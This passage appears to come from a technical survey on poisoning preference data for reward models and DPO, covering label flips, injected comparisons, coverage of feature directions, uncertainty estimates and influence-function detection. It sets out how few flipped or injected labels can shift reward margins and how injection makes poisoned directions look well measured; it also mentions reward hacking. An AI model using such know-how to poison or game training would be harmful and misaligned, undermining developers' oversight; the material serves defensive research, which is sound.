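| 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Uncertainty falls steadily as the number of comparisons grows, but exposure to flips is zero with no comparisons, highest with one, and declines as more are added.

Directions that only a few comparisons measure are the most exposed to label flips. Flips can't affect a direction that no comparison measures, but injected comparisons can, because no honest labels counteract them. Ten injected comparisons that agree with one another set an unmeasured coefficient to 3.36, but they would move it by only 0.18 if added to 100 evenly split honest comparisons.

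Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nika and colleagues that the number of poisoned pairs needed to mislead the trained model is proportional to the size of the original dataset, which seems to make injection hard when the dataset is large. One would expect this in directions that honest data cover. In a direction absent from the honest data, only the penalty limits the attacker, so the number of injected comparisons needed to reach a given coefficient depends on how the developer scales the penalty. If λ is fixed relative to the summed loss, the number needed doesn't depend on how many honest comparisons there are. If the developer averages the loss over N comparisons and fixes the penalty relative to that average, λ in the formula above grows in proportion to N, and so does the number needed.

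Small eigenvalues of Σ do not by themselves identify the directions that are easiest to flip, because comparisons in directions with the same eigenvalue can have different leverage. One comparison of length 1 and 10,000 comparisons of length 0.01 both give an eigenvalue of 1 and, for even contests, the same uncertainty. But one flip moves the coefficient by about 2.86 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, so the second case needs about 100 flips to move the coefficient as far.

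### Splitting the uncertainty in two

With many features, a single calculation shows how much of a margin's uncertainty comes from thin coverage and how much from absent coverage. Let A = H + λI, the information matrix plus the penalty. The usual variance of the margin along w is wᵀA⁻¹w. Since A⁻¹ = A⁻¹(H + λI)A⁻¹, it splits into

wᵀA⁻¹w = wᵀA⁻¹HA⁻¹w + λ·wᵀA⁻²w.

The first term is the variance due to noise in the labels. The second is the uncertainty about what the labels don't determine. If the true weights came from a normal distribution with variance 1/λ, the second term would equal the expected squared error from the penalty shrinking the estimated weights towards zero.

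In the one-direction example, the variance at m = 0 is 10, all of it from the penalty term. At m = 1, the label term is 2.04 and the penalty term is 0.82. At m = 10, they are 0.37 and 0.01. The label term is largest when the curvature from the data equals λ, so a direction is most exposed to label flips when the data constrain it about as strongly as the penalty does.

Only the label term matters for flips. It is the sum of the comparisons' squared influences on the margin, each weighted by p(1−p), so it can replace the full variance in the earlier limit on K flips. This can tighten the limit a lot. For an absent direction with λ = 0.1, the full-variance limit on the margin shift from one flip is 6.3, while the true shift is zero. Solving Au = w once gives both the label term, uᵀHu, and the penalty term, λ‖u‖².

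A margin can also combine a well-covered direction with an uncovered one. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the response with one more citation was also one unit longer, so every difference is z = (1, 1). These comparisons constrain the sum of the two weights well but don't constrain their difference at all. For a pair that differs by one citation and has equal length, the variance is 5.01 when λ = 0.1, and the label term contributes only 0.01 of that. Flipping one label moves this margin by 0.02. The model still gives the pair half the margin of a pair that differs in both respects, but only because the penalty splits the weight equally between the two features.

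### Contrasts that the sampling policy seldom produces

Annotators usually compare responses from one or a few language models, so the data contain few or no examples of contrasts those models seldom produce. In particular, the data lack responses better than those models can write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if the comparisons include no responses with high true reward, the data may not identify the reward in that range, and the training loss gives no direct signal to make such responses more likely.

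*AIR* (2025) reports an experiment on the source of the responses in preference pairs. For each instruction, the annotated responses were four from the model being trained, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and four from other models. Every pairing strategy used four pairs per instruction, with the same distribution of quality gaps. Pairing one of the model's own responses with each of the four outside responses worked best, scoring 2.56 points higher than pairs drawn only from the model's own responses and 1.38 points higher than pairs drawn only from the outside ones.

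Since the number of pairs and the quality gaps were equal, the advantage must come from which responses the pairs contrasted. That fits the coverage account, because a model's own samples tend to resemble one another. The experiment measured benchmark scores rather than feature differences, though, so it cannot say which directions the mixed pairs added. (The winning strategy is also a small star, with the model's own response as the hub.)

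The choice of rejected responses also matters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, varied this choice in a synthetic problem with 16 items and a small neural reward model. They measured coverage by what they call connectivity. This is the smallest ratio, over pairs of reward functions in the model class, of the pair's disagreement on the training comparisons to its disagreement on the test responses. For free item scores, connectivity is equivalent to the spectral gap, and for linear rewards it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

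When the rejected responses were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good, connectivity and accuracy were both low. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. In another test, choosing rejected responses to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the rewards were far enough apart for the model to learn their order.

Further training then moves the language model into the neglected regions. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) examines reward hacking, in which a language model gets high rewards for responses that people do not prefer. In the internal representation of the paper's reward model, InfoRM, hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances from the starting model's responses than normal ones did. The Mahalanobis distance has the same form as √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w), but it uses the covariance of responses, while Σ comes from differences between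 compared responses. It therefore detects responses unlike those the starting model produced. A response can be typical by that measure and still differ from its alternatives in a way that no annotator judged.

### Rare prompt types

A linear reward uses the same weights across subjects, as in the politeness example, so comparisons on common prompts can also constrain the reward on rare ones. Coverage of rare prompts is thin only where their feature differences point in directions that common prompts do not share.

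Pukdee and colleagues also measured this kind of mismatch on real data. They trained linear reward models on frozen features from Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, and tested every model on UltraFeedback prompts. They took the test labels from a strong existing reward model. Connectivity here refers to the test distribution.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy |
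|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, also gave the lowest accuracy. Both emphasize safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions, so a shortage of relevant contrasts plausibly explains the result. But within each half of the table, higher connectivity did not go with higher accuracy. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but no better accuracy, and Stanford Human Preferences has higher connectivity than UltraFeedback's own training data but lower accuracy.

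Pukdee and colleagues attribute the second reversal to UltraFeedback's larger margins. Another explanation is that connectivity describes the worst direction, while accuracy depends on typical pairs, which may hardly involve that direction. The four datasets also differ in who labeled them, and some annotators may agree more often with the model that supplied the test labels. Four datasets are too few to tell these explanations apart.

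### Attributes that both responses share

Whatever two responses have in common cancels out of z, so even an attribute that appears in every response can have no coverage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value.

Shared attributes cause a measurable problem in ensembles, which are sets of reward models trained separately on the same comparisons. Comparisons don't determine additive constants, so ensemble members can learn different ones, and their rewards for a response may differ widely even if they agree on every margin. To address this, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, adds a penalty that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each comparison close to zero.

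How responses are paired determines which attributes cancel. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which looks for preference dimensions that people can describe in words, measures variation over pairs drawn at random from a whole collection. Applied to reward-model data, this measure would include variation between prompts, which cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. To find out what the labels can determine, a developer has to measure variation over the pairs that annotators judged.

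Attributes that always vary together, such as length and citations in the example above, need new pairs that separate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses such pairs to counter biases in reward models. It exaggerates one feature of a response while keeping the others fixed, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, and adds the pair to the training data with the exaggerated version marked as worse. Mathematically this is injection, so a few pairs can correct a weight, just as a few false ones can corrupt it.

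### Principal components of preference differences

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the feature differences, the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, vary most. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to about 550,000 comparisons from a mixture that includes HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and used each component as a separate reward function. The features had 2,048 dimensions for a Gemma model and 4,096 for a Llama model.

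Their components are close but not identical to the eigenvectors of Σ, because their derivation first subtracts the average chosen-minus-rejected difference. Flipping labels changes that average, and therefore the centered version of Σ, but leaves Σ itself unchanged because z and −z have the same outer product.

In tests of the first 100 components, most of those that did well on some attribute were among the first 40, and combining more than 100 brought no further gain. The first component alone did about as well as a trained reward on RewardBench (73.5% against 73.3% for Gemma, and 86.9% against 86.2% for Llama). At least for these benchmarks, then, a small part of the feature space contains most of the useful information, and comparisons vary a great deal within it.

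Good coverage does not guarantee a suitable weight, however. On pairs that test user-friendliness, the trained Gemma reward was right 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, while components 9 and 26 were each right 79.8% of the time. The data contain plenty of variation along those components, so a lack of contrasts cannot explain the failure. A more likely reason is that the pooled labels rewarded other things. (The 79.8% is the best of 100 components, chosen with the test results in hand, so it is somewhat optimistic.)

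In a fairer test, Luo and colleagues used five labeled examples of each attribute to weight 100 components. For Gemma, average accuracy across five attributes rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. Replacing the components with random directions still gave 84.8%, so most of the gain came from fitting weights to the examples. For Llama, accuracy was 84.4% with the trained reward, 87.5% with the better of two sets of random directions, and 93.1% with the components.

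Luo and colleagues did not examine the last components, where coverage would be thin or absent, and they leave open whether these contain noise or meaningful subtleties. Methods that rank directions by variance tend to discard this part of the feature space, which is also where a few false comparisons have the most effect. Discarding it is a good defense if it contains only noise, but it leaves the model unable to reward any rare, important distinctions found there, such as whether a medical answer gives a safe dose.

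### Do uncertainty estimates find these regions?

Liu and colleagues explain that treating preference learning as regression on feature differences yields confidence intervals for margins. Several methods for large reward models simplify this approach, which affects the regions those methods can find.

An early example is Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They score a response with last-layer features e by √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M is λI plus the sum of eeᵀ over all chosen and rejected responses. For a pair with features e and e′, let z be their difference and s their sum. Then

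eeᵀ + e′e′ᵀ = ½zzᵀ + ½ssᵀ.

Half of the matrix therefore comes from what the two responses have in common, which the labels do not constrain.

Suppose there are 100 comparisons between a polite and a curt response, and every response has three citations. With λ = 0.1, this method gives the citation direction an uncertainty of 0.03, while using the feature differences between paired responses gives 3.16. The method's uncertainty is low because citations appeared often, but no comparison tested their effect, since both responses always had the same number.

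Zhang and colleagues evaluated the estimate on Anthropic's HH data and on TL;DR, a set of summaries. A 13-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences and labeled the training data for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. As they trained a language model against the smaller reward model, the smaller model's rewards drifted away from the gold model's, and the uncertainty estimate rose with the gap. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, particularly on TL;DR. Because both the gap and the distance from the original responses grow during such training, the result shows that the estimate detects drift, but not that it identifies the direction of the error.

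They also used the estimate in training, by optimizing against the least favorable reward weights within a confidence region. The objective compares each response with a reference response, which cancels part of what the two share, much as the baseline does in the pessimistic rule of Zhu and colleagues. In judgments that combined GPT-4 and human labeling, responses from this method beat those from ordinary training 31% to 20% on HH and 75% to 18% on TL;DR, with the rest tied.

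*RewardUQ* compares four approaches: ensembles of small networks on top of fixed features, ensembles of lightly fine-tuned models, random deactivation of features (dropout), and a Bayesian linear layer. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and the test set was RewardBench. The Bayesian linear layer ranked first in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. Starting from a model already tuned as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method.

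For two of the models trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods were reasonably calibrated. Predicted win probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error of the probability bounds was below 0.01. The bound error penalizes only bounds that are too narrow, so an interval from 0 to 1 for every pair would have zero error. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks the methods by how often they are both confident and correct.

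The Bayesian linear layer is the closest to the theory here, since its matrix is Σ + λI. But it bounds a margin by adding the separate uncertainties of the two responses. In the example with three citations in every response, each response has an uncertainty of 9.5, almost all of it from citations. The bound for the margin between a polite and a curt response is therefore 19.0, while the actual uncertainty is 0.10 because the citations cancel. Narrowing all the intervals by a constant factor would make them far too narrow for pairs that do differ in citations. Computing √(wᵀA⁻¹w) for the pair avoids the problem with almost no extra computation.

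### Intervals from held-out ratings

Conformal methods use held-out data to set the width of their intervals. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the distribution of ratings for a response. They adjust its intervals on a held-out fifth of the training data so that at least 90% of new ratings should fall inside. To test the result, they measure R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, on the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals.

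| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Narrow intervals seem to indicate accurate predictions, but the methods also differ in their point predictions, so some of the gain over the random half may come from a better model rather than better intervals. The lead over the best competitor is small on all three datasets.

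These intervals also cover absolute ratings rather than margins. Absolute ratings supply the constants that pairwise comparisons leave out. And an interval can be wide because raters disagree about a kind of response, even if the data contain thousands of examples of it.

The 90% guarantee holds on average over responses like those in the held-out data. If a prompt type makes up 5% of the data, the intervals could miss every rating for it and still satisfy the guarantee. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual inputs, but it assumes that the predicted distributions converge to the true ones, which requires relevant data. They acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable if the responses shift far from the training distribution.

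*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh et al., 2026) addresses that shift in a related setting, where a language model acts as the judge and a small labeled set calibrates its scores. As the trained model changes, the method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the model's current responses. This reweighting cannot help with kinds of judgment that are missing from the calibration data. If the data contain only a few relevant examples, those examples get most of the weight and determine the interval, so the calibration set also suffers from thin coverage.

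The method partly accounts for uncertainty in its own estimates, because an interval widens to the full range from 0 to 1 if the new response carries too much of the total weight. Lee and colleagues report relative gains in average accuracy over the best competing semi-supervised method of 5.2% on familiar reasoning tasks and 7.0% on unfamiliar ones. Those figures measure the trained model's accuracy, not how well the intervals locate bad rewards.

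### Why calibration is not a test against an attacker

None of these tests involved deliberately false labels. They show whether an estimate predicts errors from limited honest data, but an estimate can do that well without revealing tampering.

In the table of one-direction shifts, uncertainty is highest at m = 0, where flipping labels has no effect. Ranking regions by uncertainty therefore puts the wrong ones first if the concern is flipped labels. Splitting the variance into its label and penalty terms corrects the ranking.

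The uncertainty estimates also barely depend on the labels. For fixed features, the matrix in the *RewardUQ* version of the Bayesian layer contains only zzᵀ, so an attacker could flip every label in the dataset without changing any uncertainty estimate. Restoring the weights p(1−p) helps little. With one comparison, flipping the label moves the coefficient from 1.63 to −1.63, but p(1−p) is the same at both values.

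Injection is worse because it makes the estimate look more certain. Ten injected comparisons in an absent direction set the coefficient to 3.36 and, in the unweighted version, reduce its uncertainty from 3.16 to 0.31. The region a developer had the best reason to distrust now appears well measured, and a pessimistic training rule would no longer penalize it. Active selection of comparisons could compound the error by treating the direction as settled and collecting no honest labels there.

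Held-out calibration has the same weakness if the attacker can tamper with the held-out data. The conformal guarantee applies to new ratings from the same source as the calibration ratings. If that source includes false ratings, the intervals are valid for the mixture of honest and false ratings, but not necessarily for the honest ratings alone.

A developer could test the label term directly by flipping comparisons or injecting false ones in chosen directions, retraining, and checking whether the margins move as far as the term predicts. To guard against injection, the developer could also compute the uncertainty separately for each source of data. If a direction looks well covered in the full dataset but has no coverage without one contributor, the estimate along it depends entirely on that contributor's honesty.

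## How much survives when the network learns its own features?

Everything derived from Σ and H assumes fixed features, but many developers train more than a linear last layer. Some train a small nonlinear network on top of frozen features. Others train the language model, either in full or with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a trainable low-rank matrix to selected weight matrices. Σ then changes during training.

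### The gradient as a feature vector

Let θ now stand for all the trainable parameters and θ₀ for their values before training. If training moves them only a little, a first-order expansion gives

r(x,y;θ) ≈ r(x,y;θ₀) + ∇r(x,y;θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This is a linear reward model again. Its feature vector is the gradient of the reward, with one entry per parameter, and the feature difference of a comparison is

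z = ∇r(x,y;θ₀) − ∇r(x,y′;θ₀).

The starting rewards add a fixed offset to each margin, which changes p but not z. The formulas for leverage, variance and influence still hold with the new z. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two reward gradients, and it measures how strongly training on one response changes the reward of another.

If the network's last layer, the head, is linear, the gradient has two blocks. The first is the derivative with respect to the head's weights, which is φ, so this block reproduces the frozen model. The second contains the derivatives with respect to the encoder's parameters, which scale with the head's weights. If the head starts at zero, the second block is zero and training begins exactly as in the frozen model. If the head starts with random weights, the second block depends on the draw, so two runs that differ only in their random seed start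 with different tangent features.

Counting parameters is no longer informative. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained 42 million LoRA parameters on 15,000 comparisons. With that many parameters the gradient differences are in general linearly independent, so without a penalty every comparison has leverage 1 and the linearized model can fit any set of labels perfectly. With a penalty λ, the leverages add up to

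Σ κ/(κ + λ),

where the κ are the eigenvalues of H. An eigenvalue far below λ contributes almost nothing, so what matters is how fast the eigenvalues decay.

### A network with three weights

A toy network shows what the initial gradients capture and where they go wrong. The encoder computes b₁ × politeness + b₂ × citations, and the head multiplies that sum by a. All three weights start at 1. As in the politeness example, annotators compare polite responses with curt ones that have the same number of citations. The politeness margin is ab₁, and the margin for one extra citation is ab₂.

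These labels can change the citation margin because both margins contain a, whereas they could not in a linear model with a separate weight for each attribute. The table gives the citation margin after training matches the politeness margin to the labels. In the frozen version, only a changes. In full training by small gradient steps, a and b₁ receive identical updates, so both end at the square root of the politeness margin, while b₂ stays at 1.

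| Polite response wins | Politeness margin | Citation margin, frozen encoder | Citation margin, initial gradients | Citation margin, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.60 | 2.80 | 2.14 |

If an attacker flips enough labels to lower the win rate from 75% to 55%, the citation margin falls by 0.60 in the fully trained network, although no comparison involved citations. The initial gradients predict a fall of 0.45, and the frozen model predicts 0.90. So an attribute that never varied in the data is no longer safe from label flips if it shares parameters with one that did. The initial gradients reveal this connection and give its size correctly near the starting point, but at a win rate of 99% they overstate the citation margin by 30%.

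### When the features stay put

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives the two conditions that the approximation needs. Each update must change the output by about as much as the gradient predicts (linearization), and the gradient must stay close to its initial value (fixed features).

Their proof covers very wide pretrained networks that can already nearly solve the task, so that the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is small when fine-tuning begins. They meet this condition by recasting classification as filling in a blank with a word such as "great" or "terrible". They point out that a task with a randomly initialized head cannot meet it, and the usual reward model has such a head. DPO adds no new head, but it also fails the condition. The trained model starts out equal to its reference, so it gives every recorded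 winner a probability of one half, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each margin starts at half its maximum size.

Experiments on 14 language tasks were consistent with this, since the kernel performed well only when the researchers used prompts. A developer might get closer to the kernel regime by computing the reward from the model's probabilities for words like "good" and "bad" instead of adding a new head.

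The optimizer also matters. Adam rescales each parameter's update separately. For early training with a small learning rate, Malladi and colleagues approximate Adam by a method that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Under this approximation, if each step uses a single comparison, the size of the update depends on neither p nor the length of z, and a flip reverses the update. A defense that ranks comparisons by length, as Trim-K does, would have little basis for its ranking.

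Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, accept that fine-tuning is not always in the linear regime, so they add a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², to push it toward that regime. Under squared loss, they prove that the parameters move a distance of at most a constant divided by λ. Their bound on the gap between the network and its linear version grows in proportion to training time, so it is of little use for long runs. Performance also suffered at the largest λ they tried.

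For the Bradley–Terry loss, a similar limit on the distance takes two lines to derive. If all rewards start equal, the loss over N comparisons starts at N log 2. As long as training never raises the penalized loss, the penalty can't exceed that amount, so

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2N log 2/λ).

This holds for any labels, so an attacker cannot push the parameters out of this region by flipping labels. The bound doesn't establish whether the gradients are nearly constant inside the region, because that depends on how curved the network is.

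Theorems for networks trained without such a strong pull require enormous width. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) derives confidence bounds for neural preference models from a version of Σ built from gradient features. In its units, the statistical error shrinks like 1/√W for a network of width W, but the bound also contains an approximation error of order t^(7/3)/W^(2/3) after t comparisons. With depth and penalty fixed, and ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the approximation error below the statistical error requires a width of about t^14, which is 10^28 for 100 comparisons. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) bounds the parameters' drift by 2√(T/(Wλ)) after T rounds, again provided that the width exceeds a polynomial in the other quantities. Ordinary networks may well behave linearly without meeting these requirements, but the theorems don't imply it.

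Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime in practice. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) states that it does in practical settings. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues cite the experiments of Malladi and colleagues as evidence that it sometimes does not. Both could be right, for different tasks and learning rates. A developer can check a particular reward model by measuring how far the gradients of a few hundred margins rotate during training. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a similar check on LLaMA-3-8B.

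### What a flip adds to the loss

One part of the linear theory needs no approximation. Let m(θ) be the margin by which the model scores the recorded winner above the loser. Flipping a label changes its loss from −log σ(m) to −log σ(−m), which adds exactly m(θ). Flipping K labels therefore adds the sum of their margins to the loss, whatever the model.

In a network, flipping a comparison shifts the loss gradient by ∇m(θ), the gradient difference at the current parameters, instead of by a constant z. Yang and colleagues prove this identity for DPO and for reward models in an appendix to their attack paper. In the toy network, flipping a politeness comparison shifts the gradient by (b₁, a, 0), which is (1, 1, 0) at the start and (1.48, 1.48, 0) once training has fitted a 90% win rate. The term a flip adds to the loss is also nonlinear in θ, so flips now change the loss's curvature. The earlier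 limits on K flips hold only for parameter changes small enough to leave ∇m(θ) nearly unchanged.

Yang and colleagues list three obstacles to extending their attack theory. The attacker has to run a backward pass through the network for every comparison, whereas the linear case needs only feature differences. Flips that cancel the gradient at the attacker's target make the target a stationary point, but it need not be the best fit, or even a point that training would reach. Because the loss is no longer strongly convex, a small leftover gradient doesn't guarantee that the trained parameters are near the target.

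In the toy network, suppose the attacker flips so many labels that the curt response wins most comparisons. Starting from equal weights, training then shrinks a and b₁ together towards zero and stalls at that stationary point, where the politeness margin is zero. Opposite signs for a and b₁ would fit the labels better, but exact gradient steps from equal weights never produce them.

When the reward model is trained separately, the identity describes only that model's loss. The effect on the language model also depends on how the developer optimizes against the reward.

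### The cheapest attack when features can adapt

With fixed features, an attack that reproduces a target reward must match d sums, one per feature. Kusaka and colleagues ask how few label flips an attack could need, in the worst case, if the network could learn any features that express the target reward. The choice most favorable to the attacker is a single feature equal to the target reward. The d constraints then reduce to one: the label changes, each multiplied by the target margin of its comparison, must add up to the same total as in the original attack. The attacker can therefore concentrate the flips on the comparisons with the largest target margins.

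The single constraint can greatly reduce the number of flips an attacker needs. Suppose 81 unrelated prompts have 100 evenly split comparisons each, and the attacker wants a margin of 2 at one prompt and 0.1 at each of the other 80. With a separate feature for every prompt, this takes about 238 flips, 38 of them at the first prompt. Under the single constraint, 48 flips at the first prompt are enough.

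Kusaka and colleagues consider this bound too conservative as a basis for defense. Training may settle on a different solution or stop early, and the convenient features may not exist. The example suggests a more basic problem. After the 48 flips, the first prompt's record is 98–2 and the others are still 50–50. A network that can adjust each prompt separately would fit these labels better than the target does, with a margin of 3.9 at the first prompt and zero at the rest. The single constraint makes the target optimal when only the head is trained and the convenient features stay fixed. The bound is a valid lower limit on the number of flips an attacker needs, but that minimum will generally not be enough under full training. The bound also doesn't show that fully trained models are easier to attack than frozen ones.

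### Tests on fully trained language models

Kusaka and colleagues also tried their method on three language models, training all the weights with DPO. The original attack, RLHFPoison, flipped 5% of the labels to make responses longer. Kusaka and colleagues then computed a smaller set of flips from the model's features before training, as if those features were frozen. The table lists their results by the number of comparisons per feature. Length increases are relative to the same model trained on the unflipped labels.

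| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Length increase, original attack | Length increase, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
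| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The saving rises with each increase in the number of comparisons per feature. On a third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, the models had more features than training comparisons, and the method saved nothing. This pattern closely fits the fixed-feature theory, but it almost had to, because the savings are calculated from the initial features and would be the same if the network were never trained.

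If the initial features predicted the outcome of full training, the two length columns would agree except for the effects of rounding to whole labels. But the effect fell by half for Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF and grew by half for Llama 2 13B on PKU-SafeRLHF. Both differences are many times the reported standard errors. The two Llama results on HH-RLHF are too noisy to interpret, with standard errors of 36 and 55 percentage points for the original attack.

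The table also lacks a comparison with an attacker who makes fewer flips. If the length effect is roughly proportional to the number of flips, leaving out 30% of them at random would reduce the effect by about 30%. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the effect fell by more than that.

### Small networks on frozen features

A small network on top of a frozen encoder is an intermediate case, and it has a convergence theory. Sun and colleagues prove that the preference probabilities predicted by such a network approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. They assume that the embedding is known and fixed, that the true preference probabilities are smooth, and that the optimizer gets close to the best possible fit. Up to logarithms, the error shrinks like

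n^(−s/(s + d)),

where d is the dimension of the embedding and s increases with smoothness. With s = 4 and d = 4,096, halving the error takes 2^1,025 times as many comparisons. The theorem thus proves convergence without explaining why reward models work with the amounts of data people really have. A useful rate would need more structure, for instance a reward that depends on only a few directions of the embedding. The matching bound for margins has p(1−p) in the denominator, so it is weakest for lopsided contests, as in the linear model.

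Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on a network of this kind in their defense paper. They compressed frozen 384-dimensional features to 32 dimensions and fed them into eight nonlinear units, with 272 trainable parameters in total. They flipped 30% of 6,000 labels from Stanford Human Preferences, choosing them by their exact gradient shifts at the attacker's target. Since these shifts now change during training, they ran each defense once with the shift lengths computed at the start and once with the lengths recomputed every 500 steps, over 10,000 steps of training. The table gives the divergence from the policy trained on clean labels, averaged over three runs.

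| Training method | Lengths from the start | Lengths recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.213 | |
| Trim-K | 0.297 | 0.294 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.141 | |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.115 | 0.106 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.128 | 0.122 |

The six methods ranked in the same order as in the log-linear test. When only 5% of the labels were flipped, the penalty again did more harm than the attack.

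Recomputing the lengths reduced the divergence by between 1% and 8%, so the initial lengths were almost as useful as the current ones. Neither identified the flipped labels well. Trim-K's discarded set contained 41% of them at the start and 44% after the last update. If zero differences are as common here as in the full dataset, randomly discarding comparisons with nonzero differences would catch about 38%. Because the encoder stayed frozen, the test doesn't show how quickly initial lengths go out of date when the whole model trains.

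### Influence functions for reward models

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Removing a comparison moves the margin along w by about

−(1 − p)·wᵀH⁻¹z,

where z and w are now gradient differences at the trained parameters. This is the flip formula multiplied by 1 − p. If the model gives a recorded result a probability of 0.99, flipping that label has about a hundred times the effect of removing it. Published influence scores measure the effect of removal, or of extra weight, so a developer who worries about flips should divide them by 1 − p. Otherwise the labels that the model fits best will look harmless.

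The usual scores make more sense for finding labels that someone has already flipped. Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses in one experiment and 4.17% to favor flattering ones in another. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and scored each comparison by its estimated effect on the loss over a clean validation set. A randomly chosen flipped comparison ranked as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. With detectors based on distances between embeddings or on the model's confidence, the figure was about 60%.

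As few as 50 validation examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With validation examples from another dataset, the figure for length fell to 62%. The method also found errors in the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

These results show that reward gradients are useful for finding false labels. They are weaker evidence for the role of H⁻¹, because the method uses the DataInf approximation, which replaces the inverse of an average matrix with an average of inverses. Suppose half of all comparisons cover one direction and 1% cover another, each with a gradient of length 1, and the penalty is 0.01. The correct values of H⁻¹ are 2 and 50, so the second direction is 25 times as exposed. DataInf gives 50 and 99, a ratio of only 2, so it loses most of the contrast between thin and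 thick coverage.

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) avoid this shortcut by solving a linear system in H iteratively. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the 10% of examples scored most harmful and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

They also removed the most helpful 30%. Accuracy fell to about 56% when they chose those examples by influence, and to chance when they chose them by plain gradient similarity, which omits H. A noisy estimate of H seems a more likely cause than their suggestion that H is close to the identity matrix around helpful examples, which would make both methods work there. The solver used a fresh batch of only 20 comparisons at each step for a matrix with about 1.2 million rows. If H were close to the identity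 there, the two rankings should agree about which examples are most helpful, but their agreement was close to random.

### Do the predictions match retraining?

None of these experiments compares the predicted and actual shifts of individual margins. Min and colleagues relabeled the comparisons they had flagged and retrained, and validation accuracy improved. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias pruned and then retrained. At best, such results show that a group of labels together had an effect in the expected direction. Min and colleagues add that comparing their scores with exact influence values is computationally infeasible for large language models. Kusaka and colleagues come closest to testing the initial features, and their two clearest discrepancies are in opposite directions.

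No one appears to have published the direct test for a fully trained reward model. To run it, the developer would use the gradients from before training to predict how far a given set of label flips should move each margin in a list, then flip those labels, retrain all the weights and compare the results with the predictions.

Because of noise between training runs, measuring the effect of a single flip takes many runs. If a flip moves a margin by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 800 runs with the flip and 800 without it. For a group of flips with ten times the effect, eight runs with the flips and eight without them are enough.

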